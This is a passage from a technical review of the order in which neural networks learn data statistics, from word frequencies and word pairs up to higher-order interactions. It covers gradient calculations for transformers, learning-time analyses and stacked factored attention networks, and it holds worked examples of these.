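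The same pattern appeared in a two-layer network, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which applies attention to patches of an image. Random starting weights might have caused it, because each neuron then computes a randomly weighted sum of many inputs, which tends to be nearly Gaussian. To check this, Refinetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. The pretrained network learned faster but went through the stages in the same order. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the results were weaker. The simpler networks matched the Gaussian clone at first, but the deeper ones diverged from it very early.

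*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (Bardone, Merger and Goldt, 2026) reports a similar stage outside classification. They trained a diffusion model to remove noise from greyscale CIFAR-10 images. For about the first 1,000 steps, its loss on real test images was the same as on Gaussian samples with matching mean and covariances. The model then became better at removing noise from the real images.

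### Grafting and deleting statistics

Matching accuracy on a clone shows that low-order statistics are sufficient for a certain level of performance, but a network trained on real images might reach that level in some other way. Belrose and colleagues therefore trained networks only on real images and tested them on altered ones. They reasoned that a network relying on statistics up to order k should pass two tests:

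1. If researchers graft the low-order statistics of class B onto images of class A, the network should classify the results as B.
2. If researchers delete the higher-order statistics, the network should perform no worse.

The grafting test edits images to have the mean and covariances of a target class while changing them as little as possible on average. On CIFAR-10, random guessing would assign 10% of the edited images to the target class. All the networks tested did so substantially more often at some point in training. The highest figure was just over 40%, reached by a convolutional network called ConvNeXt V2 after 1,024 of 65,536 training steps. Low-order statistics clearly influenced these networks, but even the best one assigned fewer than half of the edited images to the target class at its peak, so it passed the test only in part.

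For the deletion test, Belrose and colleagues generated images that were as random as possible while matching given low-order statistics. Accuracy on images that kept only first-order statistics peaked earlier and lower than accuracy on images that also kept the covariances. Early in training, some networks did better on images with independently drawn pixels than on real ones. Later, the networks became less sensitive to low-order statistics, and their accuracy on the synthetic images often fell below chance. Similarly, Pythia's loss on unigram and bigram text fell and then rose.

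The pattern varied between datasets. For handwritten digits, accuracy on the synthetic images hardly fell later in training, probably because averages and covariances alone produce recognizable digits. For photographs of house numbers, no network did better than guessing on images with only first-order statistics. Belrose and colleagues suggest that the variety of colours, fonts and backgrounds makes those statistics a poor guide to the digit.

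### Moments of text

Pixel values are numbers, so they have averages and covariances, but tokens are not numbers. Belrose and colleagues connected the two cases by representing each token as a one-hot vector, which has one entry per vocabulary item, with a 1 for the token that occurs and 0 elsewhere. With a vocabulary of "apple" and "pear", the sequence "apple apple pear" becomes (1,0 | 1,0 | 0,1).

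A product of entries is 1 if all of them are 1 and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability that all of them are 1. For example, the second entry is 1 if the first token is "pear", and the fifth is 1 if the third token is "apple". The average of their product is the probability that a sequence has "pear" first and "apple" third. In the same way, every moment of the one-hot vectors is the probability of finding certain tokens at certain positions, and every such probability is a moment. This is why, as stated earlier, n-gram frequencies are moments in another notation.

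The result also holds for embeddings, the shorter vectors that a language model looks up for each token. Each number in an embedding is a weighted sum of one-hot entries, so a product of k such numbers expands into products of at most k one-hot entries. Two collections of text with the same token statistics up to order k therefore have the same embedding moments up to order k. This holds only for the model's input, because later layers are nonlinear and can mix statistics of different orders.

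The theorem defines n-grams more broadly than usual, allowing the tokens to be any distance apart. Second moments include how often "dragon" appears fifty tokens before "fire", as well as the frequencies of adjacent pairs. The bigram text in the Pythia experiments preserved only the frequencies of adjacent pairs, so it was not a full second-order clone of the training data, and the results only partially test the distributional simplicity bias.

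The order of a statistic also depends on whether one counts the predicted token. Refinetti and colleagues count only the input variables. If the class is the next token, the average input for the class "pear" gives how often each token occurs at each position before "pear". This statistic is first-order by their count, but it involves two tokens if "pear" is included. Similarly, a covariance within a class is second-order but involves three tokens.

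### The Taylor series argument

Belrose and colleagues also gave a general argument for why low orders should come first. It starts with L(x), the network's loss on a single input x while the weights stay fixed. If this function is smooth enough, a Taylor series around the average input μ can represent it. Averaging the series over the data gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x)] = \sum_{\alpha} \frac{\partial^{\alpha} L(\mu)}{\alpha!}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)^{\alpha}\big].$$

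Here α lists how many times each input variable appears in a product, ∂^α L is the matching derivative of the loss, and α! is the product of the factorials of those counts. The last factor is a central moment, which is a moment of the deviations from the average. For two variables, the series begins

$$L(\mu) + \tfrac12 L_{11}\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1) + \tfrac12 L_{22}\,\mathrm{Var}(x_2) + L_{12}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,x_2) + \dots,$$

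with subscripts marking second derivatives. If the terms beyond order k are negligible, the network's loss depends only on statistics up to order k.

Belrose and colleagues argue that this holds for small k at the start of training. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, products of more variables have smaller averages, and they expect this decline to roughly balance the growing number of distinct moments. As long as the derivatives are "reasonably well-behaved" at the starting weights, the factor 1/k! then makes the contribution of order k shrink very quickly as k grows. During training, the derivatives become correlated with the moments of the data, which can make the higher-order terms larger. Belrose and colleagues find it natural to suppose that the second-order term becomes important first, then the third. They also suggest that gradient descent may reduce the largest parts of the loss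 first.

This is a plausibility argument, as they present it, and the factorial does less than it seems to for text. The coefficient in the series is 1/α!, not 1/k!. For k tokens at different positions, every count in α is 1, so the coefficient is 1 whatever k is. Larger factorials appear only when the same one-hot entry occurs more than once in a product, and such terms contain no new statistics. If an entry x has the average p, then (x − p)² = (1 − 2p)(x − p) + p(1 − p), because x is always 0 or 1. It follows that

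$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_1-p_1)^2 (x_2-p_2)\big] = (1-2p_1)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,x_2).$$

This term is third-order in the series, but it contains only information about a pair.

A factorial does appear in the number of terms, since N positions contain roughly Nᵏ/k! sets of k positions when k is small, but that number still grows with k until k reaches half of N. A passage of 2,048 tokens has about 2.1 million pairs of positions and 1.4 billion triples. The low-order terms dominate only if the derivatives or the central moments shrink fast enough to outweigh this growth. The moments of ordinary text may shrink that fast, given that three-way dependence was weaker than pairwise dependence in the two books Hernández and colleagues analysed. In that case, the order of learning would come from the data and not from the factorials.

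Even if the low-order terms are larger at the start, they may not change first. Gradient descent updates depend on how the loss varies with the weights, and a large term can be less sensitive to the weights than a small one. The argument also applies only to typical terms, so a network could still learn a particularly strong three-token interaction before a weak two-token one.

Neither the conjecture nor the Taylor argument predicts how long each stage lasts. For the XOR text, where only a third-order statistic can help, they don't predict whether learning will take a hundred steps or a million.

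Ricci and colleagues found that the timing can depend heavily on other features of the data. When they set all the amplitudes in their cotton and lace images to the same value, only the phases distinguished the classes, and learning began much later. When they instead gave both classes the same natural amplitudes, still only the phases distinguished the classes, but learning began much sooner than with flat amplitudes. The natural amplitudes contained no information about the class, but they made some directions in the data much more prominent, which helped the network find the higher-order pattern. Ricci and colleagues saw the same effect in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet photographs grouped into ten broad classes.

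## Why the first gradients mostly carry word frequencies and word pairs

A short calculation gives the exact first gradient step for a small language model whose weights all start at zero. The step depends only on how often each token and each pair of adjacent tokens occurs, so longer patterns don't affect it, however strong they are.

### The first gradient step

The calculation follows the most direct path through a transformer. The current token, i, enters the residual stream as a one-hot vector, and an output matrix converts it into logits. Row i of this matrix holds one number for each possible next token j. The attention layers start with zero weights, so they add nothing to the stream. All logits start at zero, so the model gives each of the V vocabulary entries a probability of 1/V.

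With natural logarithms, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for the token that occurs and 0 for every other token. Row i affects the loss only when i is the current token. Averaging over the text gives the first change to entry (i, j), which is the step size times

$$B_{ij} = P(i)\left(P(j\mid i) - \tfrac{1}{V}\right).$$

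Here P(i) is the frequency of token i, and P(j|i) is how often j follows it. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) derive this matrix for attention-only transformers in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*. Only the output matrix changes in the first step, because the gradients of all the other weights pass through that matrix, which is still zero.

Im and colleagues keep B whole and treat it as a bigram statistic, but adding and subtracting P(j) splits it into two parts:

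$$B_{ij} = P(i)\big(P(j) - \tfrac{1}{V}\big) + P(i)\big(P(j\mid i) - P(j)\big).$$

The first part favours common tokens in the same proportions whatever the current token is. It is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column of numbers and one row. The second part equals P(i, j) − P(i)P(j), the covariance between two one-hot entries, which is zero if adjacent tokens are independent. The first gradient thus contains a unigram part and a true bigram part, but no cumulant beyond the second.

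Suppose the vocabulary is "the", "tick" and "tock", with frequencies of 60%, 20% and 20%. After "the", the next token follows these overall frequencies. After "tick", it is "the" 60% of the time, "tock" 35% and "tick" 5%. After "tock", it is "the" 60% of the time, "tick" 35% and "tock" 5%. The table gives the entries of B, except those that follow by symmetry.

| Current token, next token | Unigram part | Bigram part | Total |
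|---|---|---|---|
| the, the | 0.160 | 0 | 0.160 |
| the, tick | −0.080 | 0 | −0.080 |
| tick, the | 0.053 | 0 | 0.053 |
| tick, tick | −0.027 | −0.030 | −0.057 |
| tick, tock | −0.027 | 0.030 | 0.003 |

After "tick", "tock" is seven times as likely as another "tick", yet the first gradient step barely raises the logit for "tock". The unigram part of the step lowers that logit because "tock" is uncommon overall, and this almost cancels the increase from the bigram part.

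### Why frequencies come before pairs

Both parts are present from the first step, but they differ in strength, which helps explain why models resemble word frequencies before they resemble word pairs. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces at right angles to one another, and the size of each piece is its singular value. In the example, the unigram part is one such piece, with a singular value of 0.217, and the bigram part is another, with a singular value of 0.060.

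Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, calculated how strength affects learning time in a linear network with two weight matrices in a row. A language model has a similar pair: an embedding matrix that turns tokens into vectors, and an output matrix that turns vectors into logits. Let v and w be the sizes of the weights in the two matrices along a direction of strength s. Under gradient flow, in suitable units of time,

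$$\frac{dv}{dt} = w\,(s - vw), \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = v\,(s - vw).$$

Each weight's rate of change contains the other weight, so both grow slowly while they are small. If they start equal, their product u = vw, which measures how much of the direction the network has learned, follows

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u).$$

Going from a small value ε to within ε of the final value s then takes about (1/s) ln(s/ε) units of time. Ignoring the logarithm, a direction with half the strength takes twice as long. The learning curve is S-shaped, with a long flat start and a fairly sudden rise. In simulations, linear networks with small random starting weights followed these curves closely. So did a network with a nonlinear activation function, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this match probably depends on the task.

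While u is much smaller than s, it grows like e^(2st), so a moderate difference in strength becomes a large difference in progress. In the three-token example, suppose u starts at 0.001 in both directions. By time 12.4, it has reached half its final value in the unigram direction but only 7% in the bigram direction, where it doesn't reach half until time 34. A model with these two matrices would therefore learn to favour common tokens well before it learned that "tock" follows "tick".

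Saxe and colleagues assume squared error and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, neither of which holds for language models. This matters little at the very start of training, because early growth depends only on the gradient at uniform predictions. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, B. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) apply Saxe and colleagues' result to a simplified next-token predictor with squared error, which they describe as a first-order approximation of cross-entropy near zero.

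Their experiments show a similar order. A two-layer transformer trained on sentences about organisms distinguished animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data, and learned finer categories such as "lives in water" between the 40th and 200th. In a separate test with two common and two rare classes, the model first predicted the most common class for every input. It then learned to distinguish the two common classes, and later to recognize the rare ones.

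The result requires two matrices. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), a linear network with a single matrix learns all directions at about the same time, whatever their strength. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, study a single matrix that predicts the next token from the current one, again with squared error. After t steps of size a, the share of the error that remains in row i is

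$$\big(1 - a\,P(i)\big)^t.$$

After ten steps of size 1 in the three-token example, 0.01% of the error remains in the row for "the" and 11% in the row for "tick". Within a row, though, the unigram and bigram parts shrink at the same rate. Such a model would move from uniform guessing straight towards the bigram frequencies, learning them sooner after common tokens than after rare ones. It would never go through a stage of predicting plain word frequencies in every context.

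A unigram stage therefore needs weights that different contexts share. The embedding and output matrices are shared in this way because all tokens pass through the same directions in the residual stream. In models that have an output bias, it is shared even more directly, since it adds the same amount to token j's logit in every context. Its first gradient is exactly P(j) − 1/V.

The unigram part also has to be stronger than the bigram part, which the algebra doesn't guarantee. If all tokens were equally common, the unigram part would be zero and the first gradient would contain only pairs. But natural text roughly follows Zipf's law, as Kunstner and Bach note, with the kth most common word appearing at a frequency proportional to 1/k. In a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, these frequencies give the unigram part a strength of 0.017. A single pair of tokens could match that only if its share of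 all adjacent pairs were about 1.7 percentage points higher than chance predicts. However, many related pairs can add up to a strong direction, so the order depends on the text as well as the network.

### How the gradients reach the attention layers

Im and colleagues follow the training of their attention-only transformer beyond the first step. Each layer has a value matrix, which determines what an attended token adds to the residual stream, and a query-key matrix, which determines how much attention the current token gives to each earlier one. Each layer also has attention scores that depend only on the distance between tokens. Tokens stay one-hot, so every matrix has a row and a column for each vocabulary entry.

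The weights start to move one after another, because each gradient is a product that includes other weights:

1. In the first step, only the output matrix changes.
2. In the second step, the value matrices start to change, because the output matrix they depend on is no longer zero.
3. In the third step, the query-key matrices and distance scores start to change. Their gradients pass through both the output matrix and a value matrix.

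After t steps of size a, the output matrix is approximately taB. The gradient of a value matrix is proportional to the output matrix at the time, so its steps grow as a, 2a, 3a and so on, each multiplied by another a. They add up to t(t−1)a²/2, or roughly (ta)²/2. The gradient of a query-key matrix contains the product of the other two, and its coefficient is

$$\left[3\binom{t}{4} + 2\binom{t}{3}\right]a^4 \approx \frac{(ta)^4}{8}.$$

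These coefficients multiply matrices that Im and colleagues build from three statistics of the text. Two of them are the bigram mapping, B, and the interchangeability mapping, BᵀB, which links tokens that tend to follow the same tokens. In the three-token example, the interchangeability entry is 0.006 for "tick" and "tock" and −0.016 for "the" and "tick". In TinyStories, a dataset of children's stories, this mapping links "they" to "she" and "happy" to "sad".

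The context mapping records which tokens occur anywhere earlier in a text. Before the query-key matrices change, attention is uniform, so each of the first k tokens has a weight of 1/k. Apart from a centring term, the entry for a next token i and an earlier token j is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{m=1}^{k} P(x_{k+1} = i,\; x_m = j),$$

where T is the length of the text. In TinyStories, "fish" has strong entries for "pond", "lake" and "water". The probabilities in the formula all concern two tokens, so this is a pairwise statistic, even when the tokens are far apart. It also pools all distances, and so cannot distinguish a "pond" two tokens back from one fifty tokens back.

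The second step can therefore learn a link such as the earlier example of "dragon" and a "fire" fifty tokens later. The leading term for the value matrix combines the context mapping with B. As long as attention stays uniform, each earlier token contributes separately to the logits, and the contributions are summed. By the earlier definition of interaction order, such a model can represent only pairwise interactions, however many attention layers it has.

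Once the query-key matrix is no longer zero, the weight on an earlier token can depend on the current token. The two tokens can then jointly affect the prediction of the next one, which is a three-way interaction. In the XOR text, however, every entry of B is zero, so an attention-only model starting from zero would stay there. This is an extreme case of the plateaus that can follow the early steps.

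### The sizes of the three terms

The table shows how much the three kinds of weights differ after five steps of size 0.01. It compares the coefficients with the largest errors the theorem allows, for one attention layer and texts of 100 tokens.

| Weights | Coefficient | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Output matrix | 0.05 | 0.0075 |
| Value matrix | 0.001 | 0.0015 |
| Query-key matrix | 0.00000035 | 0.0004 |

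Multiplying the coefficients along each path roughly estimates its effect on the logits. The product is 0.05 for the direct path and 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005, for the path that carries long-distance pairs. The path that allows three-way interactions also includes the query-key coefficient, so its product is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

However, the error bound for the query-key matrix is over 1,000 times its coefficient. The formal versions in the appendix have the same bound, 13(ta)⁵T, so this isn't a slip in the informal theorem. A theorem for a single layer starting from zero lowers the bound to 6(ta)⁵T, which is still over 500 times the coefficient. For many steps and texts of 100 tokens, the general bound falls below the coefficient only if ta is less than about 0.0001. The version for random starting weights rules this out because it requires a step size of at least 1/T.

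The theorem therefore doesn't establish what the query-key matrix looks like after five steps. It does show that the query-key matrix is still very small, because the matrix that the coefficient multiplies is constructed so that it can't be enormous. The bound is larger than the coefficient for the value matrix too.

Even for the output matrix, the bound is smaller than the leading term only if the norm of B (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is above 0.15. The norm is 0.22 in the three-token example, but the theorem doesn't cover that example because it requires a vocabulary of at least 500, and the norm can be much smaller when no pair makes up a large share of the text. The guarantees are much tighter at the start of training. The first step is exact when all weights start at zero, and after the second step the error in the output matrix is at most a²/√V.

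The theorem also covers only a short stretch of training, because the total step length ta must not exceed either 1/(12L) for L layers or 5/(8√T). With 12 layers, the texts must be at least 2,304 tokens long, and at that length the version for random starting weights covers at most 16 steps. Those starting weights must also be tiny, with a standard deviation of at most about 3 × 10⁻¹² for steps of size 0.01, texts of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 3,000.

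### Comparing the predictions with trained weights

In experiments, the agreement is much better than the error bounds guarantee. Im and colleagues trained a three-layer attention-only model on 200-word passages from TinyStories, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. They compared its weights with the predicted matrices using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices differ only in overall scale. With a step size of 0.005, the similarity stayed at or above 0.998 for every kind of weight during 100 passes through the data. Each pass took 32 steps, for a total of about 3,200, while the theorem covers only the first five.

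In a second run, with steps ten times as large, all the similarities were still at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss, in natural-log units, had fallen from 8.00, the value for uniform guessing, to 5.35. The predicted directions therefore still describe the weights well even after the model has learned a fair amount.

Because the unigram part can dominate B, an output matrix with no information about pairs can still match the prediction well by cosine similarity. In the three-token example, the unigram part alone has a similarity of 0.96 to the whole of B. Im and colleagues compared the trained weights with B as a whole, so their results don't show when each part emerged. The results also don't directly test the growth coefficients, because cosine similarity ignores overall size.

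Im and colleagues also removed the predicted direction from one matrix at a time in the second run's model. Removing it from the output matrix raised the loss from 5.35 to 8.29, which is worse than uniform guessing. Removing it from a value matrix raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53, and removing it from a query-key matrix raised it to at most 5.36. This order fits the predicted sizes, but the test shows how much the trained model depends on each term, not when the model learned that term.

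Im and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-1.4B, a standard language model. They passed each vocabulary entry through the model separately, because the model's weights don't correspond directly to pairs of tokens, and compared the patterns of similarity between tokens with the predicted ones. Early in training, the embeddings matched the theory strongly in every layer, and the attention weights did so in every layer except the first. The match then weakened gradually, starting with the earlier layers. Attention heads diverged from one another sooner in a middle layer than in layers near the beginning or end of the model.

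Pythia also has feed-forward layers, which the theory does not include. These could matter for interaction order, because a nonlinear layer can combine the current token with an average of earlier ones even while attention is uniform. In Pythia-1.4B, leaving out the feed-forward part of a layer's output made little difference to the match with the predicted patterns, except in the first layer. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent on the whole dataset at every step, and other optimisers scale the gradients differently.

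### Attention can lag behind the output layer

A small example shows why attention may have to wait, even without Im and colleagues' exact starting conditions. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, trained a transformer with one attention head to detect whether a string contained a particular symbol. The prediction is an attention-weighted average of the output weights β, minus 1. If symbol i receives a share γᵢ of the attention, increasing its attention score changes the prediction at the rate

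$$\gamma_i\Big(\beta_i - \sum_j \gamma_j \beta_j\Big).$$

If all the output weights are equal, the gradient on attention is zero for every symbol, because moving attention from one symbol to another leaves the attention-weighted average unchanged. Attention receives a useful gradient only once the output weights differ in a way that relates to the task.

Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that the order of the training steps matters for this task. If training starts with uniform attention, takes one gradient step on the attention scores and then trains only the output weights, the model fails for at least one target symbol. If a step on the output weights comes before the attention step, further training of the output weights can bring the loss as low as desired.

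They also trained both layers together, using strings from an alphabet of 50 symbols. It took 31 steps for the attention on the target symbol to exceed the attention on every other symbol by 0.1, and 127 steps to exceed it by 0.9. The output weights had started to separate before this. The same order appeared in all six tasks they tested, though in one the output layer led only briefly.

In a version of in-context bigram prediction, where the model learns pairs from the current input, accuracy was 26% when the attention step came first and 100% when an output step came first. These runs used random starting weights, so the result doesn't depend on starting the weights at zero.

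A task that required two symbols to be present was an exception. Training only the attention gave 94% accuracy, about the same as the output-first schedule, although training everything together reached 99%. The model for this task had four heads, and Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that some random output weights may already have favoured a target symbol. Wider models might therefore depend less on learning the output layer first.

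Checkpoints of larger models fit parts of this account. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports that, in language models with separate matrices for input embeddings and output, the output matrix changed much more than the input matrix, especially early in training. This is consistent with the output layer learning first, but it doesn't show which statistics the changes encoded.

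The factor P(i) in B also implies that weights for common tokens receive larger gradients. Consistent with this, *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou, 2025) reports that in Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, the embeddings of frequent words and function words, such as "the" and "of", settled sooner than those of rarer words, which kept some trace of their random starting values.

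## How stacked attention layers learn interactions of increasing degree

An attention-only model can represent only pairwise interactions while its attention is uniform. To study how higher-order interactions arise, Rende and colleagues designed a network whose depth limits the order of interactions it can represent. They trained it on artificial sequences with known interactions, then used it to generate text with interactions of limited order for testing ordinary transformers.

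### One layer of factored attention

Standard attention calculates its weights from the tokens. In factored attention, the weights depend only on the positions. To predict a masked token at position i, one layer of factored attention gives the candidate c the logit

$$z_c = \sum_{j \neq i} A_{ij}\, V(c, x_j).$$

A holds one trainable number for each pair of positions, and V holds one for each pair of vocabulary entries. Every context token adds its own term, so this layer has no interactions above order two.

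The layer also matches a pairwise probability distribution exactly. Suppose the probability of a whole sequence is

$$P(x) \propto \exp\Big(\tfrac12 \sum_{i \neq j} J_{ij}\, U(x_i, x_j)\Big),$$

where J and U are symmetric. Physicists call this a generalized Potts model. To get the probabilities for one token given the rest, hold the other tokens fixed. Any term without x_i is then the same for every candidate and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The remaining logit for c is the sum of J_ij U(c, x_j) over j, which is the layer's formula with A = J and V = U.

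Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model*, using 3,000 sequences of 20 tokens drawn from such a distribution with a vocabulary of 20. One layer of factored attention reached the lowest possible loss and recovered J. One layer of standard attention did not reach that loss, but adding two more layers improved its accuracy. The single layer probably fell short because standard attention weights must add up to 1, so changing one token alters the weights on all the others and the contributions are no longer separate.

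But a single factored layer cannot represent every pairwise pattern, because it uses the same table V at every distance and only rescales it by A_ij. If "of" strongly predicts "the" one position later, and "dragon" predicts "fire" fifty positions later, the layer has to fit both links with one table and one set of position weights.

### How squaring raises the order

To go beyond pairs, Rende and colleagues stacked factored layers and squared the output of each layer except the last. A skip connection also passes each layer's input forward unchanged. In a two-layer network, the earlier layer, with weights A′ and V′, computes

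$$\lambda_{j\beta} = \sum_k A'_{jk}\, V'(\beta, x_k)$$

for each position j and each coordinate β of the vector at that position. The last layer receives the original tokens plus the squares of these numbers, so the logit is

$$z_c = \sum_j A_{ij}\Big[V(c, x_j) + \sum_\beta V(c,\beta)\,\lambda_{j\beta}^2\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is pairwise, as before. Expanding the square gives

$$\lambda_{j\beta}^2 = \sum_k \big(A'_{jk} V'(\beta,x_k)\big)^2 + 2\sum_{k<l} A'_{jk}A'_{jl}\, V'(\beta,x_k)\,V'(\beta,x_l).$$

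Each term in the first sum depends on one context token and the candidate c, so it adds another pairwise contribution. Each term in the second sum multiplies numbers from two context tokens, which makes a three-way interaction with c.

This is enough to solve the XOR text, in which the third token is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The earlier layer can add 1 for each context token that is 1 and subtract 1 for each that is 0. The square of the result is 4 when the tokens match and 0 when they differ. The last layer can then subtract this square from 2 to get the log-odds that the third token is 1, which are −2 for a match and 2 for a mismatch. Scaling up these log-odds brings the loss as close to zero as desired.

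Each further squaring doubles the number of context tokens that one product can contain. A network with n layers has n−1 squarings, so its products contain up to 2^(n−1) context tokens. Counting the predicted token, the highest interaction order is

$$2^{\,n-1} + 1.$$

By this formula, one layer reaches order two, two layers reach three, three reach five, four reach nine and six reach 33. An appendix to the paper gives the limit as n+1 instead, but the algebra supports the formula above. The formula gives only the maximum order, and a network cannot represent every interaction up to that order. With a vocabulary of 10,000, a full table of 33-way interactions would have 10^132 entries.

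*Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) reports a similar limit in a network without attention. The network adds up the embeddings of L tokens, raises each coordinate of the sum to the power K, and converts the result into logits. Raising the sum to the power K produces products of up to K tokens. Yao, Hang and Xu trained the network on modular addition, where the answer is a remainder and any set of fewer than L tokens gives no information about it. The network could learn the task when K was at least L, but not at all when K was smaller.

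### Learning four-token interactions in stages

The depth rule concerns what a network can represent. To see when a network learns interactions of each order, Rende and colleagues generated 25,600 sequences from a distribution in which tokens interact in groups of up to four. Each sequence had 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 10. They trained networks with one, two and three factored layers to predict masked tokens, using batches of 256 sequences, so each pass through the data took 100 steps.

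To get reference points for the loss, they also trained models whose logits had exactly the form of a two-token or three-token distribution, with freely adjustable interaction strengths. The final losses of these models indicate how well any predictor limited to interactions of order two or three can do on the four-token data.

The one-layer network ended at the best two-token loss, the two-layer network at the best three-token loss, and the three-layer network at the lowest loss possible for the full distribution. These results fit the depth rule, but they would fit a limit of n+1 equally well, because three layers reach order four under either formula.

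The three-layer network's loss fell in steps. It levelled off first at the lowest value achievable with two-token interactions, then at the lowest achievable with three-token interactions, before falling to its final level. In this controlled case, the network therefore learned lower-degree interactions before higher-degree ones.

Rende and colleagues also tracked how far each layer's weights had moved from their starting values. The last layer moved first, as the loss approached the two-token plateau. The middle layer followed, and the network reached the three-token plateau. The first layer began to change only near the end of training. Training updated all three layers at every step, so the procedure did not impose this order.

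The data, unlike the XOR text, contained useful statistics at every order. A pairwise approximation improved the predictions, and a three-token approximation improved them further.

### Why the last layer moves first

Rende and colleagues explained the sequence by calculating the gradient flow of a two-layer network. To keep the calculation manageable, they made each token a single real number and used squared error. The network always predicts x₀ from the other tokens:

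$$y = \sum_j b_j\big(x_j + \lambda_j^2\big), \qquad \lambda_j = \sum_k W_{jk}\,x_k.$$

Here b holds the last layer's weights and W the earlier layer's. Writing e = x₀ − y for the error, the average gradient flow is

$$\dot b_j = \mathbb{E}\big[e\,(x_j + \lambda_j^2)\big], \qquad \dot W_{jk} = 2\,b_j\,\mathbb{E}\big[e\,\lambda_j\,x_k\big].$$

If W is zero, every λ is zero, so W has no gradient whatever the last layer does. The last layer does have a gradient. With h_j = E[x₀x_j] and C_jk = E[x_jx_k], its weights follow

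$$\dot b = h - C\,b.$$

They approach C⁻¹h, the solution of ordinary linear regression, exponentially, and move fastest in the directions in which the context varies most. Because this solution depends only on averages of products of two tokens, the last layer learns the pairwise part of the data. If the data are Gaussian, the solution gives the exact conditional average of x₀.

In practice, W starts close to zero instead of exactly at it, so what matters is whether small weights grow or shrink. While W is small, each of its rows follows

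$$\dot W_j = 2\,b_j\,M\,W_j, \qquad M_{kl} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(x_0 - \sum_m b_m x_m\Big)\,x_k\,x_l\Big].$$

M measures whether the error left by the last layer is correlated with products of two context tokens. Multiplying out the brackets leaves only three-token correlations:

$$M_{kl} = \Gamma_{0kl} - \sum_m b_m\,\Gamma_{mkl}, \qquad \Gamma_{ijk} = \mathbb{E}[x_i x_j x_k].$$

A row grows if the matrix b_jM has a positive eigenvalue, which makes W = 0 unstable. Rende and colleagues found that when W starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix, zero is stable only if the matrix with entries b_kM_kl is negative definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are negative.

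For Gaussian data with mean zero, all three-token correlations vanish, so M is zero and the squared terms only add to the error. Rende and colleagues proved that no W gives a lower loss than W = 0, whatever the last layer's weights are, so even a very small penalty on large weights returns W to zero. In their simulations with purely pairwise data, the earlier layer's weights vanished during training.

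Because of the factor b_j, the earlier layer grows quickly only if the last layer has already found something to learn. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent coin flips with values −1 and 1, and compare two targets:

- x₀ = ½x₁ + ½x₁x₂, which has a pairwise part and a three-way part
- x₀ = ½x₁x₂, which has only the three-way part

M is the same for both targets, with ½ in the two off-diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere. For the first target, b₁ approaches ½, after which the weights in row 1 of W grow like e^(t/2). If all weights start at 0.001, those in row 1 reach 0.1 after about 10 units of time. For the second target, the last layer has no pairwise pattern to learn, and the skip connection pushes its weights towards zero. If the weights in a row of W have size w, b settles near w², so w grows at a rate of only w³. The weights then take about 500,000 units of time to grow from 0.001 to 0.1.

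Learning the pairwise part can thus make the three-way part much faster to learn, even when the three-way part is equally strong in both datasets. This also helps explain the order of learning in the four-token experiment without assuming that low-order patterns are stronger.

Rende and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation is limited to tokens with one coordinate and does not predict how long each stage of the experiment lasts. It also does not explain the order of the first two layers in the three-layer network. When both are close to zero, each adds its own squared term to the last layer's input, and their effects have the same form, so nothing in the two-layer calculation favours the middle layer.

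### Other attention networks

Troiani, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks*, found that networks whose attention depends on the tokens also learn the last layer first. They generated random Gaussian inputs, labelled them with a two-layer attention network, and trained an identical network to recover its weights. With stochastic gradient descent, the trained network began to recover the last layer after one pass through the data, but recovered the earlier layer only once the last was almost perfect. In a three-layer version, which they studied with a different algorithm, the last layer needed the least data and the two earlier layers seemed to need about the same amount. This agrees with the idea that the earlier layers play similar roles at first.

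When Troiani and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to classify real questions by topic, the order was reversed, and the earlier layer approached its final weights before the later one. This network differed from the artificial case in several ways, including its use of embeddings from a pretrained BERT model and a separate output layer after the attention layers. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that transformers trained on text always learn their last attention layer first.

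*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) defines a simple solution differently, as one with few active units, such as neurons or attention heads. In its analysis, a simplified attention model learns with one head, then with two, and so on. Each head already computes a cubic function of its input, so adding a head can make the solution more complex without raising its degree. The analysis of training over time covers only two-layer networks, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that deep networks with skip connections may also become more complex by starting to use more layers. The factored network behaves this way, and each layer it starts to use can raise the degree.

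### Making clones of real text

Rende and colleagues trained factored networks on text and used them to generate clones. They could not directly calculate the best two-token or three-token approximation to the true distribution of natural text, because nobody knows that distribution.

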